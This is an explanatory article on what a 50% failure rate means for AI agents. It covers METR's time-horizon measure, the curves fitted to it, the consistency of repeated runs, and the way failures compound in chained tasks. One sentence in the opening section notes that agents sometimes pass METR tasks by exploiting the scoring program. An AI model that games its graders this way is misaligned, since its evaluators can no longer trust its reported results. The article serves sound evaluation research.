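# When an AI agent fails half the time: what a 50% error rate means for unsupervised professional work

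## What does a 50% failure rate measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. For example, it may open files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again before it reports that the job is finished. Employers have begun to give agents work that programmers, analysts and office staff used to do, and on some of that work about half of all attempts fail. People often misread this failure rate, and it isn't enough on its own to decide whether an agent can work unsupervised.

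METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. One of its researchers, David Rein, described a typical small task in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. Someone has to write a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a data file of 50 or 100 rows in a specified way. This takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one perhaps 15 to 30. In one run, an agent receives the same file and instructions and works until it submits an output, which is then checked against the correct one. If five of ten fresh runs produce the correct output, the agent's success and failure rates on this task are both 50%.

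In practice researchers average the rate over a task class, meaning a group of tasks alike in kind and difficulty: say, fifty data-processing jobs of about this length. (The average leaves open whether the agent fails at random on all fifty or always on the same twenty-five.)

A 50% failure rate measures how a model performs with particular tools, on a particular set of tasks, against a particular standard for success. If any of these conditions change, the rate changes too, even when the model stays the same. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page on which the organisation tracks its results, describes how much each of them matters. Before a test, METR chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it, and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. It also caps the time and the amount of text that a run may use.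 Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when METR judges the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. Human reviewers also look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program, and re-score them where necessary.

### Where the 50% figure comes from

The best-known use of the 50% level is METR's "time horizon", introduced in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, so METR uses that time to measure difficulty. Agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge each step needs.

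METR first times people on the tasks. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that keeps one very slow worker from dominating. The suite has 228 tasks. In one of the shortest, a person reads a few file names and picks the file likely to contain a password, which takes seconds. The task with Rein's data file falls in the middle. One of the long tasks is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside it). Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well on tasks of this sort.

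METR then runs each agent on each task, usually six to eight times, and scores every run as a pass or a fail. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the agent's results. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. With the logarithms multiplied out, it is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

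Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted for each agent. The slope *β* determines how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *t/h* is 1 and *p* is one half, whatever the slope. So *h* is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

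Barry gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. If we round that to 12 hours and assume a slope of 0.6 for illustration, the formula gives a 60% chance of success on a task that takes a person 6 hours (*t/h* = 0.5), 50% at 12 hours, and 40% at 24 hours. The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. The agent already fails four times in ten on tasks half that long, and it still completes a fair share of tasks twice that long.

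The curve runs from near 100% down to near 0%, so it has to cross 50% somewhere. Every agent therefore has some task length at which it fails half the time, and a better agent has a longer one. Saying that an agent "fails half the time" means little without specifying the tasks. The neat crossing point is also partly a product of the formula. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the same kind of curve to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and treats it as a convenient shape, not as an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems. On those puzzles, a different formula, in which success decays exponentially with human time, ranked the models in much the same order.

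The main reason for using 50%, rather than a level that an employer might accept, is that it is much easier to measure. A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, so a small error in the measured success rate moves the estimated task length only a little. Near 99% the curve is almost flat, and by the formula above the same error moves the estimate about 25 times as far on a logarithmic scale. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR by Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original work, explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The choice of 50% does not imply that work of this quality is good enough.

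### The current values and how far to trust them

Horizons have grown quickly, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 three years later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 figure. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, to the tracker, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

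METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from the news site The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

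The one-week figure is best treated as approximate, since it comes second-hand through the press. Kwa says METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models near the limit of the task suite. If a factor of two applied here, a 40-hour horizon could be 20 to 80 hours. The 3.6-month doubling time is also much shorter than the long-run trend, which Kwa gives as one doubling every six to seven months. The long-run trend multiplies the horizon by 3.3 to 4 in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about ten.

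Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which Barry considers the most important source because some 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours. When he left out the 34 publicly available tasks, most models' horizons changed little, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning optimisation problems at which it excels. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. However, when METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new values mostly fell within the old intervals, so the intervals seem to be about as wide as they should be.

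The estimated 50% horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the data. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole logistic curve. When Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

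The human task times are also uncertain. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Barry estimates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might cut the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though he cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds a bias in the opposite direction. METR discards the attempts in which people failed, and taking them into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, so the pace of growth is much more certain than the horizon of any particular model. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks, but testing this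 would require data that METR has not released.

The formula makes a more basic assumption, that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for the agent, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 5 hours to 10. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the same for all models, that could rise or stay level but not fall as tasks got longer.

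The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. For an agent, a typical half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult than a typical two-minute task. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. To check that they were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian used each version to predict results on families of related tasks that had not been used to fit it. Their curve predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures.

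Most of the improvement from the correction is for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their warning about longer tasks seems more pressing. The roughly straight relationship may not continue past about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the old suite, and a horizon of a working week is longer than that.

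### What the horizon does not measure

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up piece by piece. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up, so short jobs do not add up to a long horizon. Tasks below the horizon are not necessarily safe to delegate. Kwa notes that some work, where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot, is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

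The human hours can also overstate how long a task would normally take. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would be quicker. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. At that extreme, a task that METR counts as ten hours would take the person who normally does it one hour.

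The other common mistake is to apply the software number to other kinds of work. When METR used its method in other fields, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where the agent has to read a screen and click on things. If that ratio still held, a model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes in visual computer use. The ratio dates from 2025 and may well have changed, so this example is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

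In some fields, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether an AI agent will succeed, so a horizon in hours has little meaning. METR found this with tasks that involve understanding video. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found only a weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The problem can also arise in software. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of priced programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and whether a model could do it. Kwa, who would have expected pay to track working hours, writes that he still does not know why.

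METR acknowledges that its tasks also differ from ordinary work in that a program can score them automatically, they involve no dealings with other agents, and very few of them penalize a mistake. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes from these and other shortcomings that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This seems too harsh. The time a task takes a human predicts an agent's success well within METR's suite, so the measure can rank models and show how fast they improve on that kind of work. But the objection holds for anyone who wants to know how often an agent will fail at processing insurance claims or drafting contracts, because a horizon measured on software tasks cannot supply that rate. The only way to get it is to run the agent on those jobs and score the results by the standard the employer applies.

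## Does the agent fail on the same tasks every time?

Two agents with the same 50% success rate can behave very differently. Suppose an employer gives both the same 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 50 and never solves the rest, while Agent B has an even chance on every task. After one run per task, each has solved about 50. The employer can see the difference only by running the same tasks again.

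Researchers use two measures for this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds. It comes from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed. It originated in *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, because a company wants such requests handled correctly every time. For one task with success chance *p* and three runs, the formulas are:

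$$\text{pass@3} = 1-(1-p)^3 \qquad \text{pass}^3 = p^3$$

The reported 50% error rate is an average over all tasks, so it can describe agents that fail in different ways. Agent A fails on the same half of the tasks every time, while Agent B has an independent 50% chance of failing each time it attempts any task. Agent A scores 50% on both pass@3, the share of tasks completed at least once in three runs, and pass^3, the share completed in all three. Agent B fails three times in a row on one task in eight, so it scores 87.5% on pass@3 but only 12.5% on pass^3.

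A user who knows which 50 tasks agent A can do can give it those and do the rest by hand. Running it again on a failed task wastes money. Any of agent B's results may be wrong, so someone has to check them all. Retrying works well with agent B, though, and if the check is reliable, three attempts yield a correct result on seven tasks in eight.

### How real agents divide

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

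This makes a retry much less useful than the 50% average suggests. Suppose that, of 90 such tasks, the agent always solves 30, always fails 30, and has an even chance on each of the 30 with mixed results. The first run leaves about 45 failures, 30 from the tasks it always fails and 15 from the mixed ones. If someone reruns all 45, only the 15 mixed tasks can succeed, and about half of them will. That is about 7.5 successes in 45 attempts, or 1 in 6, rather than 1 in 2.

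The 1 in 6 figure is rough. It may be too high, because it assumes even chances on every mixed task. If the agent had an 80% chance on half of them and a 20% chance on the other half, a retry would succeed only about 1 time in 9. The figure may also be too low, because the usual six runs per task cannot prove that a task is hopeless. An agent with a 10% chance of success fails six times in a row more than half the time.

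*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the problem as sampling at two levels: first a task, then runs at that task. The variance of the results accordingly splits into a part between tasks and a part between runs at the same task. If *ρ* is the share that lies between tasks and *p̄* is the average success rate, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure works out as:

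$$r = (1-\rho)\,\bar p$$

A retry never works for agent A, where *ρ* is 1, and works half the time for agent B, where *ρ* is 0. With the even split into thirds, *ρ* is two thirds, so a retry works 1 time in 6, as before.

Several groups have published repeated runs of newer models. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests coding agents on programming the rules of video games. *E-Bench* (2026) covers multi-step work in software products and gives no credit for partly correct results. The 11 models it tested averaged 54.6% per run. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times at its low reasoning setting on 50 desktop tasks from the OSWorld collection. The last column of the table is derived from the published results, except for the GPT-5 figure, which assumes even chances.

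| Model and test | Runs per task | Success rate | Solved in every run | Solved in some runs | Solved in no run | Retry succeeds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR | 6 | about 50% | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max, *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 45.4% | 27.8% | 34.7% | 37.5% | 21% |
| Kimi-K3, *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 34.7% | 15.3% | 36.1% | 48.6% | 18% |
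| GLM-5.2, *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 34.7% | 22.2% | 26.4% | 51.4% | 13% |
| Kimi-K3, *E-Bench* | 3 | 73.8% | 58.8% | 28.8% | 12.4% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Aggarwal and colleagues | 5 | 87.2% | 84% | 4% | 12% | 6% |

Qwen-3.8-Max fails a little more than half the time, and its tasks again fall roughly into thirds: solved in every run, in some runs, and in none. If it had the same 45% chance on every task, it would solve 84% of them at least once in three runs and 9% every time. It actually solved 62.5% at least once and 27.8% every time. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 have the same average on the game tasks, but GLM-5.2 solved noticeably more of them in all three runs. The mixed group is larger than the table shows, because a task with a 50% chance of success has the same result in all three runs a quarter of the time.

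GPT-6 Astra comes close to agent A. Thirty of its 32 failed runs were on the same six tasks. Its success rate was far above 50%, so this does not show that it would be equally consistent on work it fails half the time. Its consistency also depended partly on the setup, since the number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five when Aggarwal and colleagues gave it a faster connection to the screen.

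Luck can matter much more on difficult work. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. In three runs, the model solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one of them every time. Of the 32 easy tasks, it solved 18 at least once and 7 every time.

An agent can look more erratic in one test than in another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports two series of repeated runs with Anthropic's Sonnet under the same configuration. In one series, results varied between runs on 25% of 87 tasks. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, they varied on 23, or 46%.

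### Why identical runs differ

A language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random, and an early difference changes what the agent sees and does afterwards. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used ten runs of each of 500 programming tasks. Those runs diverged within the first few percent of their text, according to the summary of that paper in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

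A small early difference can decide the outcome of office work too. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The testers reset the software to the same state before each run, so the differences came from the agents.

Turning off the deliberate randomness does not remove all the variation. The hardware rounds numbers slightly differently depending on how it groups the calculations, which depends on how busy the servers are. These differences can change a word the agent writes, and then the action it takes.

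### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made the broadest comparison. The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran each task five times. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Their measure of outcome consistency is:

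$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

*T* is the number of tasks, and *p̂ₜ* is the share of runs at task *t* that succeeded. For agent A, every share is 0 or 1, so every square is 1 and *C* is 1. For agent B, the shares approach one half as the runs accumulate, and *C* approaches 0. With only five runs per task, though, the runs can't split evenly, and agent B would score 0.2 on average by chance. An agent whose tasks fell into thirds, as GPT-5's did, would score about 0.73.

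In the overall results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Four of the agents have success rates close to one half, between 46.7% and 52.8%. Their consistency scores are 0.55, 0.67, 0.69 and 0.73, so one matches the split into thirds and the other three are more erratic. (The scores in the preprint are not comparable. Its formula mistakenly gave a zero to every task with mixed results, which the group corrected in the final version.)

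Consistency is good only when the success rate is high, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The weakest agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80 for consistency.

Over the two years of model releases, success rates rose steadily, but consistency did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. They agree that a model good enough never to fail would also be consistent, but point out that current agents are far from that. Two agents with equal success rates can also fail in different patterns, as Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2 did on the game tasks. The results for GPT-6 Astra, which the study did not include, suggest that strong models can become very consistent on tasks they have mostly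 mastered.

The group also tested whether an agent still succeeds when someone words the request differently. They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times, keeping the meaning but using the abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences people actually type. They scored each agent by dividing its success rate on the rewritten tasks by its rate on the originals, capped at 1. The agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96.

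The agent with a 52.8% success rate had the lowest score for rewording, and would therefore solve only about 40% of the reworded tasks. That agent also scored 0.73 for consistency, the highest of the four agents with success rates near one half. The agent with the least consistent repeated runs, at 0.55, had the highest score for rewording. Repeating an identical instruction therefore does not show how well an agent will do when a colleague phrases the request differently.

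Rewording caused bigger losses on GAIA than on τ-bench, where most of the leading models coped well. This is probably because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a question can search the web for something entirely different. Technical faults, such as a tool timing out, caused little loss for most of the agents.

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so each task moves the success rate by almost 4 percentage points. They left out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Such errors are especially misleading here because an agent graded against a wrong answer key fails every time, which looks like a fixed weakness. The researchers also used only one scaffold per benchmark and turned off deliberate randomness in models that allowed it. They warn that agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than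 these figures suggest.

### Predictable and random failures in practice

An employer can assign the tasks an agent would fail to people, but only if someone can recognise those tasks in advance. Repeated tests show which of the tested tasks an agent always fails, but new tasks usually arrive only once, so the employer has to find out what the failed tasks have in common. If they are all invoices in a foreign currency, for example, a clerk can take those. If nothing visible connects them, agent A's failures on new work are as hard to foresee as agent B's. Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents how confident they were, with mixed results.

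Even perfect sorting removes only some of the failures. Suppose an employer has 90 jobs that divide like GPT-5's tasks into 30 the agent solves reliably, 30 it solves about half the time, and 30 it never solves. If the employer identifies all of the last 30 and gives them to people, the agent still gets about 15 of the other 60 wrong. Its failure rate drops from one half to one quarter, and because the remaining failures are random, only checking the results can catch them.

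A few repeated runs can expose erratic behaviour, but they are weak evidence of reliability. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task succeeds five times in a row only about 3% of the time. An agent with a 90% chance does so 59% of the time, even though it fails one job in ten. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average scores measure what a system is capable of, not how dependably it performs, and recommend reporting how often all of several runs succeed. They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a second copy of an agent shouldn't count as an independent safeguard.

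Variation between runs can also be useful. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would not be much help, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may want to leave consistency out of the assessment for such work. Variation also helps in programming when good tests exist: agent B can solve 87.5% of the tasks in three attempts, while agent A never solves more than 50%. In both cases, a person or a test selects among the attempts before any of them takes effect. An agent that issues refunds directly has no such selection step, so it could refund the same customer more than once if it made several attempts.

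## What does 50% on one task imply for shorter, longer and chained tasks?

If an agent completes half of all four-hour tasks, an employer will want to know how it would do on a one-hour task, or on a long project made up of several such tasks. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a skilled person would need. Statisticians call such a risk a hazard. If it is constant, the chance of success halves over each further stretch of a certain length, just as a radioactive substance decays:

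$$p = 2^{-t/T}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, which serves as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day horizon therefore has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

To find the longest task on which the agent reaches a required success rate *q*, we set *p* equal to *q* and solve for *t*:

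$$t_q = T\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the fraction is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, it is 0.0145, or about 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours would reach 80% on tasks of 77 minutes and 99% only on tasks of about 3.5 minutes. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires tasks about a tenth as long, so the agent would reach 99.9% only on tasks of about 21 seconds.

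Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every 3.6 months, the wait would be just under two years.

### How well the model fits

Ord plotted his constant-hazard curve against METR's results for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curve and others worse. Overall, the two fitted about equally well, although Ord's has one adjustable number per agent and METR's has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

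The prediction was much worse for a later AI model, Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older task suite. The constant-hazard model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's published figure was 27 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, the constant-hazard model predicts a failure rate of about 6%, compared with 20% on METR's curve.

Some of this gap probably comes from METR's method. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon instead of estimating it separately. Kwa points out that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall because the agent got better at the hardest tasks. Success on those tasks makes the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

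Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When Barry changed those failures to successes in the data for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Barry's note for METR also describes a mistake in the fitting program that made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons. The mistake was corrected in March 2026, and the figures for Opus 4.5 date from before then.

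Barry's alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon 54 minutes. The constant-hazard model would then predict an 80% horizon of 60 minutes, so the gap would almost disappear. But those extremes are the most favourable values for recent models in general, so the choice of curve probably explains only part of the difference.

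The suite METR used in 2025 also has only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong. And Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for agents. The 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in that range, so a small error in the measured success rate can move it a long way.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

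The gap could also mean that the hazard isn't constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up his original hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second parameter, *k*, for how the hazard changes. At *k* = 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it declines. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every agent, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord took this to mean that agents are most likely to fail early, so they do worse on short tasks than his original model predicts, and better on long ones.

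Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. He had expected its *k* to be closer to the human value because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was mediocre, but its *k* was much like that of other agents.

Another explanation, which Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper, is that tasks of the same length may differ in how risky they are per minute. Suppose an agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then about 3 hours. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, but the true one is 40 minutes, because the risky tasks already fail often at that length. At 6 hours the agent succeeds 39% of the time instead of the predicted 25%, and almost all of those successes are on the safer tasks. The hazard therefore appears to decline even though it is constant within every task.

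Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can never distinguish these explanations, but that repeated runs can help. If the hazard is constant, two runs at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run at a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. This holds however much the tasks differ, provided that long tasks contain the same mix of safe and risky ones as short tasks. If both short runs succeed more often than the long run does, the risk must grow faster than task length.

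Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no good evidence of a declining hazard. For the five strongest models in the older data, all comparisons between runs from separate batches pointed to a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. Results for nine of the ten strongest models pointed to a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The test also rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data, for instance that task difficulty does not change with length in other ways.

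Even a rising hazard could mean either that errors build up during a run or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately harder for agents. Telling these apart would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths. For now, Ord's conclusion that agents become safer as they go along looks premature. But his original rule that the 80% horizon is a third of the 50% horizon is still unreliable, because a mix of safe and risky tasks is enough to make it fail.

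### Why 99% horizons are out of reach

Horizon estimates become far more uncertain at higher success rates. The table extends METR's old 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 in three ways. The logistic and Weibull curves both pass through METR's published 50% and 80% horizons. The 99% figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
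| Constant hazard | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 4 minutes |
| Logistic | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 2.5 seconds |

The last two curves agree at 50% and 80% but differ by a factor of almost three at 99%. METR's results fit the Weibull and logistic curves about equally well, but Ord mentions a case where the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic curve's. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Running the same tasks more times would not resolve this uncertainty, because a 99% horizon depends on rare failures across many different kinds of task. Measuring one would take about 300 tasks in each band of task length, which is more than METR's whole suite contains.

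In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. According to Zhao, the 80% horizon then changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty or one drawn at random. An employer who needs 99% reliability on ten-minute jobs cannot tell from a 50% horizon whether an agent is that reliable, and would have to test it on several hundred such jobs.

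### Five stages in a row

Much professional work consists of stages that depend on one another. To produce a market report, for example, an agent might collect figures, clean them, analyse them, draw charts and write the text. If a mistake at any stage spoils the report and each stage succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or 3%. If each stage succeeds 80% of the time, the chance is 33%. For all five to succeed half the time, each stage has to succeed 87% of the time.

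Checks between stages greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to complete a chain. Suppose a perfect check follows every stage, the agent repeats a failed stage until it passes, and every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. A stage with success rate *p* then takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so five stages at 50% take ten. If the only check comes at the end, the agent has to repeat the whole chain after each failure, which takes 32 full runs on average, or 160 stage attempts.

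| Success rate per stage | All five succeed first time | Average stage attempts, check after every stage | Average stage attempts, check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 10 | 160 |
| 80% | 33% | 6.3 | 15.3 |
| 95% | 77% | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Ten attempts is only the average, and the employer would have to allow 16 to be 95% sure of finishing. Splitting a task into stages helps only if failures are caught before the agent builds on them. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with a 4-hour horizon has an 87% chance of completing each fifth of a 4-hour task, but its chance of completing all five in a row is still only 50%.

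In practice, the assumption about retries is the one most likely to fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either passed every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. If a third of all stages are impossible for the agent, as a third of the tasks in the previous section seemed to be for GPT-5, the chance that a five-stage chain contains no impossible stage is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. In the other 87% of chains, the agent would retry forever unless someone stepped in.

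The check will not be perfect either. If a stage succeeds half the time, and the check catches nine out of ten failed results and never rejects a good one, about 91% of the results it accepts will be correct. After five such stages, the whole report has a 62% chance of being right. As with the refunds in the previous section, the agent cannot safely repeat a stage that sends emails or makes payments.

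The 3% figure can also be too pessimistic, because the stages may not be independent. If a project is easy throughout or hard throughout, the agent tends to succeed or fail at all the stages together, and the chance of finishing the chain could approach 50%. A single long task may also not behave like a chain. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the constant-hazard model gives a 3% chance of success on a 20-hour task, the same as for five 4-hour stages in a row. METR's logistic curve, with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, gives 28%. One possible reason for the slower decline is that an agent can notice and fix its earlier mistakes.

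### Do errors compound or get repaired?

People seem to recover from mistakes better than agents do. In METR's data, Ord found that people succeeded about half the time at tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would reduce that to about 6% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Part of this gap could come from averaging over people of different ability, just as a mix of tasks can make the hazard seem to decline.

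In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how language models perform as a task gets longer. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the instructions.

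All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns more than half the time. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, the chance of an error-free run would have fallen to 50% after about 69 steps, but the models made mistakes more often as they went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns given to the models so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Having its own mistakes in the record makes a model more likely to make new ones, and this happened in larger models too.

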